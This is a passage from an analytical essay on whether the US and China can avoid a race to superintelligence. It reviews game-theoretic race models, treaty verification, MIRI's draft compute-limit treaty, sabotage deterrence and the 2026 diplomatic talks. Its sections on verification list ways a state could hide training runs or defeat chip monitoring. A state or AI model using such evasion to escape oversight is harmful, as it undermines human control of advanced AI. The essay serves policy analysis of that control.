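Information about whether a rival has stopped has a different effect. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two companies and found that cooperation is easier when each can see the other stop, because a company that stops knows its rival will notice. Even then, each would prefer to stop second. In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), they found that restraint is harder to sustain when companies keep new models secret until release, since a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.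 So rivals may be safer if they can check each other's restraint without learning exactly how close they are. That could be difficult, because the same inspection might reveal both.

### Four possible worlds

Armstrong and colleagues allowed a disaster to be at most as bad, relative to a rival's success, as each team's enmity implied, and they let teams adjust their safety gradually. Roussel and colleagues give governments a simpler choice, to race or to pause, and make the cost of disaster a separate number with no upper limit. Their model has four variables:

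- **The capability gap** is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- **The winner's advantage, W,** runs from 0, where it doesn't matter who wins, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of catastrophe, C,** measures how bad uncontrolled superintelligence would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- **Technological uncertainty** measures how unsure countries are of what it takes to build superintelligence. It gives the weaker or slower side a better chance.

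In this model, a country that pauses takes every precaution and has no risk of causing a catastrophe if it wins. A country that races is more likely to win but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Pausing slows a country down but doesn't take it out of the contest.

The variables produce four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both countries pause regardless of what the other does. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, each wants to match the other's choice, and both prefer pausing. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

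A simplified example shows where the borders are. Suppose two countries are equally capable, and one that races while the other pauses wins 90% of the time. Each values a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 1 − W and a catastrophe at −C.

| Who races | This country wins safely | The rival wins safely | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Only this country | 76.5% | 10% | 13.5% |
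| Both | 42.5% | 42.5% | 15% |
| Only the rival | 10% | 76.5% | 13.5% |

The first case is W = 1, where a safe loss is worth nothing. If the rival pauses, racing adds 26.5 percentage points to a country's chance of a safe win and 13.5 points to the chance of catastrophe. Racing is then worthwhile only if 0.265 is more than 0.135 × C, so C must be below about 2. If the rival races, racing too adds 32.5 points to the chance of a safe win and only 1.5 points to the chance of catastrophe, so it is worthwhile if C is below about 22.

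When C is below 2, both countries race, and this is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 2 and 22, they are in the Trust world, where it is stable for both to race or for both to pause. Above 22, a country should pause even if its rival doesn't. The middle range is wide because a country that pauses alone reduces the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 13.5% and gives up most of its chance of winning.

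With W = 0.5, a safe loss is worth half as much as a safe win, so a country has more to lose by racing, and the thresholds fall to about 0.5 and 10. If C is 1, for example, countries that expect the winner to take everything will race, while countries that expect the loser to keep half the benefits can agree to pause.

The thresholds are easier to judge using the fourth premise's comparison between losing control and a rival's victory. For both values of W, a country should join a mutual pause if it thinks losing control would be at least three times as bad as the rival's safe victory. To pause alone, it would have to think losing control would be about 23 times as bad. Many people who fear both outcomes would put the ratio between these figures.

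These results depend heavily on how much speed a country gains by cutting corners. Roussel and colleagues also consider a case with more technological uncertainty, where a lone racer wins only about 68% of the time. When W = 1, this lowers the thresholds for C from 2 and 22 to about 0.8 and 2. Pausing alone becomes much more attractive because the careful country still has a good chance of winning.

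Only unequal countries can end up in Subversion. Suppose that W is 1, C is 3, and the frontrunner would win 95% of the time if both countries raced or both paused. The frontrunner does better to pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard does better to race, which raises its chance of being first from 5% to 32%. A large lead may therefore make the leader careful and its rival reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, suggests that which effect matters more depends on hostility. A weak laggard, or one that is only moderately hostile, waits until it has caught up before using a dangerous technology. But when hostility is high, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the results. This is a problem for the plan to build up a lead and then slow down, especially if the leader has announced that it intends to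 dominate.

### Where the 15% comes from

Roussel and colleagues based their 15% on expert surveys. They report that median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In an older survey, experts gave a 31% chance that the long-run effects of AI would be bad or extremely bad. Among the heads of the leading companies, according to the LessWrong post, Amodei and Musk have both put the danger at 10% or more, Altman has called it "not zero", and Hassabis has called it "definitely non-zero".

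These are opinions about an event with no precedent, and experts who disagree this much can't all be well informed about it. The surveys were also about the danger from AI in general, while the model's input is the extra danger from racing instead of pausing. Someone who gives a 15% chance of disaster might think that racing accounts for almost all of it, or that careful developers would face nearly the same danger.

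The table repeats the illustration with other figures for the danger of racing. Its thresholds compare losing control with the rival's safe victory, each measured against one's own safe victory.

| Chance that a racing winner causes a catastrophe | Join a mutual pause if losing control is at least this many times as bad | Pause alone if losing control is at least this many times as bad |
|---|---|---|
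| 5% | 9 | 76 |
| 15% | 3 | 23 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 9 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 4 |

If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, someone who fears a permanent tyranny almost as much as extinction would refuse even a mutual pause, but at 50% nearly everyone should accept one. Between those levels, the choice depends as much on people's values as on their estimates of the risk.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. But much of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and made winning the race official policy. The warning in *Qiushi* in November 2026 is newer evidence for their view, but no major government has yet acted as if C were above the first threshold.

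### Starting a race and leaving one

RAND's model leads to a similar rule by a different route. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that one of two countries will certainly build AGI. The first to build it receives A and the second receives B. If either country speeds up, both pay a shared cost for the extra danger. Let x be the chance that a careful country is first when its rival speeds up. Speeding up alone then gains

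(0.5 − x) × (A − B).

Suppose x is 10% and A − B is 10, so the gain is 4. If the shared harm is below 4, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both speed up. If it is above 4, both being careful is stable, but so is both racing. Either country can cause all of the harm by racing alone, so a country whose rival is racing gains nothing by being careful, however large the harm.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries choose again each round until one builds AGI. Restraint then depends partly on what each country earns before that happens. In the example, let the shared cost be 2, which by itself would create a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, restraint can still hold if a careful country earns at least 0.22 more per round than it would by breaking away. If the chance is 50%, it must earn at least 2 more. Cooperation is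 therefore harder when AGI is close. It is also hard when faster companies make more money, as they probably do now. Threatening to race permanently after any cheating can help, but only if AGI is far enough away for the cheater to suffer from the race.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic because the race in Tan's model has already begun and each country expects the other to go ahead. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever caused it, so each country faces the same risk whether it acts or waits. The prize for being first therefore determines when each country acts. Making the catastrophe worse does not slow either country down, and it increases the number of situations in which they race despite expecting a harmful result. Tan calls these situations the "suicide region" and expects that even serious accidents would not deter the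 racers.

The illustration of Roussel's model shows that this can be nearly true. When the rival is racing, one country's choice changes the chance of catastrophe by only 1.5 percentage points, so C matters only if it is enormous. But the cancellation is complete only if a pause affects neither the danger nor the rival. Tan also assumes that coming second is worth almost nothing. If the winner had to share the benefits, countries would have much less reason to hurry, and with enough sharing the suicide region would disappear.

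Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two companies can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. A disaster, which would end both companies' profits, becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge. When the risk is low, the companies race. When it is moderate, racing and restraint are both stable, and when it is high, racing is no longer stable. Here a leader that pauses does reduce the danger, and the other company can see the pause and has its own reasons to avoid disaster. Faster safety research also makes restraint easier to sustain, but it never completely rules out a race.

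The main difference between the two models is whether a rival would respond to a pause. Tan's assumption fits a rival that is about to finish and can't see what others are doing, while Fudenberg and Koh's fits companies that watch one another closely over several years. A later RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that dangers that build up over time could also create conditions for cooperation. If these models are right, governments that want to stop a race should do so early.

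### How much time a race costs

Most of these models treat speed as a single choice, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) follows three companies month by month, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, chosen to maximise their combined gain, it takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 4%. If they keep racing but must each spend a quarter of their compute on safety, the chance falls only to 54%. One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

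The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. The huge benefit of delay depends on another assumption, that a year of safety research makes every later system about 64% less dangerous. If researchers need the most advanced systems to learn anything, as Amodei argued about the models of 2023, waiting will help much less. It could even add to the danger, because people would spend longer living with systems they can't yet control.

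*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same approach to two countries. The follower is six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less to copy. This supports the hope that a lead can provide more time than its length in months. But some rules that reduce the leader's risk increase the world's risk, because they slow the leader late in the process and let the follower catch up when both systems are very dangerous.

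While both countries pause, their stocks of chips keep growing, so a country that cheats can advance faster than it could have at the start. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time drops from 12 months to less than 6 after two years, and the pause stops being stable after about 19 months. The exact timing depends on invented costs, but any agreement that freezes AI capability without limiting chip production has this problem.

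### What real people do, and what the models leave out

All of these models assume that the players calculate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a simple race in pairs. In each round, safe development moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Unsafe choices also earned more right away, but they raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or drawing, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players could not know when the race would end.

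People chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. The opponent's last move mattered more. In the fullest analysis, an unsafe move nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, so the game didn't test how people treat a danger to everyone. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that officials would slow down just because an expert raised the estimate of danger from 60% to 90%, particularly if they thought they were losing.

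The models also treat each country as a single decision-maker. An American president faces an election every four years and may care more about being blamed for losing the race than about a disaster that might happen later. Companies inside each country also compete with one another, and a government can restrain its own companies more easily than it can restrain a foreign power. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, one anonymous expert thought industry could do "very easy things" to ease competition between companies, but was less sure about the race between countries.

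Most of the other omissions make racing look safer than it is. The two-country models leave out the dangers that a rival attacks or that the winner becomes a tyranny, both of which are central to the argument that racing is self-defeating. Roussel's model also stops when one country builds superintelligence, although the loser might carry on and take the same gamble. Rendall and colleagues add that a race makes countries more secretive and less able to cooperate on the safety research they both need. One omission has the opposite effect. A country that comes second may be able to copy the winner's work cheaply and avoid its mistakes, which would reduce the reason to race.

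Roussel's model and RAND's also assume that both sides agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose W = 1, as in the illustration, but American leaders put C at 5 and Chinese leaders put it at 1. The Americans would pause if China did. But China would race whatever the Americans did, because 1 is below the first threshold, and the Americans would then race too, because 5 is below the second. Both would also race if the estimates were reversed. Because the less worried government's choice determines whether both race, persuading it that the danger is real could do more to prevent a race than making the other government more afraid.

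## Whether rivals can be held back by agreement or threat

A government that can't persuade its rival of the danger might still be able to hold it back. The two countries could sign an agreement and check on each other, or each could threaten to sabotage the other's project. The fifth premise of the race argument is that neither approach would do better than racing. That premise is false if even an imperfect agreement or threat would leave the world safer than a race would.

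### What inspectors could check

Developers make AI more capable by using more compute and by finding better algorithms. Compute is much easier to limit, because the leading systems need thousands of expensive chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centres that use a lot of electricity. An agreement could require countries to declare their chips, let inspectors into large data centres, and cap the compute used to train any one model.

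*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten ways to detect cheating and gives an example of how to evade each. Governments can use five of them without the other side's permission: satellite images, energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Intelligence agencies already use all five to look for weapons programmes. Another three would put inspectors inside data centres, chip factories and AI companies. International inspectors have visited nuclear sites for decades, but no treaty gives anyone the right to inspect an AI data centre. The last two would have chips report their location or activity. This technology is at an early stage, and a chip's owner might defeat it just by refusing a software update.

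Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out whether the chips are training a new model or running a finished one. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a small group of chips can run a finished model, so inspectors could try to tell the two apart by the traffic between chips. But in reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its training time producing answers, which looks like ordinary use.

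No single method would stop a determined government from cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that many imperfect methods could work well together, and that good verification could encourage governments to negotiate. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit nuclear missiles in 1972, when both could count missile silos from space.

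### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each could check compliance itself as well as relying on shared inspectors.

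The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations the chips perform. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so nobody could train another model on that scale, though people could keep using existing models. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

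The limit is this low because the danger depends on how many chips a country hides, rather than what share of its total they are. Suppose a country has 10 million chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, and hides 1% of them. Those 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, while 16 chips would take about two years.

The treaty would also have to restrain countries that refuse to sign. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. Even this treaty therefore relies partly on threats, since the coalition would deny outsiders chips, then impose sanctions, and could eventually disrupt their projects by other means.

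Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up America's lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create powers that governments could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% could reasonably reject the plan. They also admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet, and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with measures that make each country's AI work more visible to the others.

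### Why better algorithms weaken a treaty

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. The table follows a model that takes just over 10^24 FLOP to train when the treaty begins, assuming this trend continues and the limits stay the same.

| Years after the treaty begins | FLOP needed for the same ability | Time needed on 16 hidden chips | Rule under the draft |
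|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | Banned |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 80 days | Needs approval |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | Needs approval |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1 day | No restriction |

Governments could lower the limits each year, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold. New ways of spreading one training run over many small sites would also help cheats, because each site could stay below the limit.

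The draft therefore bans some research as well. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how such checks might work, but leaves open which research to prohibit. The research ban is probably the weakest part of the plan, because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for many years, although the treaty it was breaking had no inspectors.

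The plan has also become harder to carry out since November 2025. It was meant to halt development before AI could automate AI research. Scher and colleagues warned that if AI could already do this, governments would need to control how people used existing systems as well as what they trained. AI now seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic considerably. A treaty signed in 2027 might therefore need inspectors to monitor what existing models are used for, which companies and governments would resist much more than controls on training.

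### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up the atomic bomb while it was the only country that had one. A report that March, largely the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and four other advisers, proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. The advisers thought inspecting national plants would not be enough, because a country could always say its plant was peaceful. If the authority alone could run such plants, any other plant would be evidence of cheating. MIRI's limit of 16 chips relies on the same idea.

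President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added that countries that broke the rules must be punished without fail, and that no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days after Baruch's speech on 14 June, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy all atomic bombs and then work out the controls. On 1 July the United States tested another bomb, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

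On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan needed Soviet agreement to go any further, and never got it. Five days before the vote, Soviet scientists had started their first nuclear reactor.

Each side's plan required the other to take the first big risk. Foreigners would survey Soviet mines and factories under Baruch's plan while America still had its bombs. Gromyko's plan required America to disarm with no way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building bombs in secret. Better terms might not have saved Baruch's plan, since Stalin already had a crash programme and probably wanted a bomb whatever the Americans offered.

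The two countries did limit their missiles a quarter of a century later, once the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. This counts against Amodei's hope that a larger American lead would make China readier to negotiate, because the weaker side may refuse a deal that keeps it behind. But unlike the Baruch Plan, a treaty on superintelligence would not require either country to hand over a finished weapon while trusting the other to keep its word, because nobody has built superintelligence yet.

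### Deterrence by sabotage

If the two countries can't agree on a treaty, each might still stop the other by threatening its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, rivals sabotage any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". They could begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the great powers are already in this situation, and say they are describing it, not recommending attacks.

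The threat of sabotage can replace racing only under demanding conditions. A government has to see its rival's project, recognise when it is becoming dangerous, and be able to disable it in time. The rival has to believe both that the threat is real and that holding back will keep it safe from attack. The sabotage also must not start a larger war.

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that these conditions are much harder to meet than those for nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power retaliates after an obvious attack, but under MAIM a government has to act before the danger arrives, based on its own estimate of what a rival's computers are about to produce. It may not detect a secret project, and sabotage may only delay one that it does detect. In 2009 and 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel,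 wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges, but Iran soon replaced them. An AI company could recover even faster if it kept a copy of its model elsewhere.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that one country could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the most likely path to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research. It argues that this could turn a lead of months into a huge one, and that no government would rely on a rival's promise to use the result peacefully. It also suggests a clearer line for rivals to watch, between AI that helps researchers, as it does today, and AI that replaces them.

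Outsiders would find it hard to tell when a company had crossed that line. Even METR's researchers, who worked inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation, could only roughly estimate how much its progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency would usually know much less.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, examines this problem. Deterrence assumes that rivals can detect when a project reaches a certain level of progress, and that stopping it there would prevent superintelligence. If recursive self-improvement takes only weeks, rivals have to set that level at a point well before it begins. The earlier that point is, the more ordinary commercial work they will have to treat as a threat.

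False alarms would then be a serious danger. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival starts a forbidden project in a given year, and that intelligence agencies would detect such a project 80% of the time but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Only about 30% of alarms would be real, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a country that had not started a project. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 1%, about 81% of alarms would be real. Threats would therefore work much better alongside the kind of inspections a treaty would provide.

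The threats could also become more dangerous over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are open to carefully designed deterrence, point out that countries will protect their AI projects against sabotage. If hacking no longer works, rivals can only threaten missile strikes, which makes deterrence less stable.

### When a government might attack

Burdette and Demelash of RAND studied this danger in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025). Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reports their finding that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because keeping leaders ignorant of how powerful AI may become seems crazy, but informing them may make war more likely.

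The same belief could also persuade leaders to sign a treaty, so a warning is safer when it comes with a realistic way for both sides to stop. Rendall and colleagues note that thinkers since Thucydides have seen shifts in power as a cause of war, because a country that expects to be weaker later has a reason to fight now. An agreement that stopped both countries would weaken that reason, whereas a race would strengthen it.

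Governments have often decided against such attacks. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered destroying China's nuclear facilities and sounded out the Soviet Union about it, but the United States did not attack, even after China tested a bomb in October 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq then put more people and money into a secret weapons programme. Leaders who expected a rival to gain permanent dominance would have a stronger motive than the Americans had in 1964, but they would be attacking a country with nuclear weapons, which China did not yet have when American officials considered attacking it.

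### What governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of advanced AI, after President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks. The two governments went a little further when Xi visited Washington in September 2026, agreeing to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a regular discussion of risks and benefits. The White House called this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The name may overstate what was agreed, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general and says that "artificial" makes it sound fake. As Xi's visit ended, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its work to China, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety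 channel* reports.

Trump sounded more cautious after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November. He told reporters the next day that super intelligence "may be too super", so he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a significant change for Trump, but notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

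China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has only one sentence about AI. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. The account does not mention guardrails. Xi may have agreed to more in private, but so far only the American side has said the meeting produced a commitment to guardrails.

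Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, described a more specific understanding, that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes it. President Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's Czech news article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether, under the new understanding, a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Both countries could fully keep this promise and still race to superintelligence.

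The competition continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's view that American laboratories must keep their lead. But arms control has started this modestly before. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and limited their missiles nine years later. If Amodei is right about how fast AI is advancing, nine years would be far too long to wait for limits on AI.

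Other countries have promised a little more. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, Al Jazeera reported. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", so Guterres will struggle to get American support.

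Some members of Congress want the United States to stop pursuing superintelligence without waiting for a treaty. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law, and Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. An American ban would not bind Chinese companies, and MIRI estimates that one of them would catch up in about six months. But it would show China that the United States could restrain its own companies, as any treaty would require it to do.

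The newest commitments are American and voluntary. TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian news report, says the companies in Trump's September accord have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Neither commitment limits how capable the companies' models may become. But the audits could help with a later treaty, because auditors who learn to check an American laboratory will have some of the skills that inspectors would need in a Chinese one.
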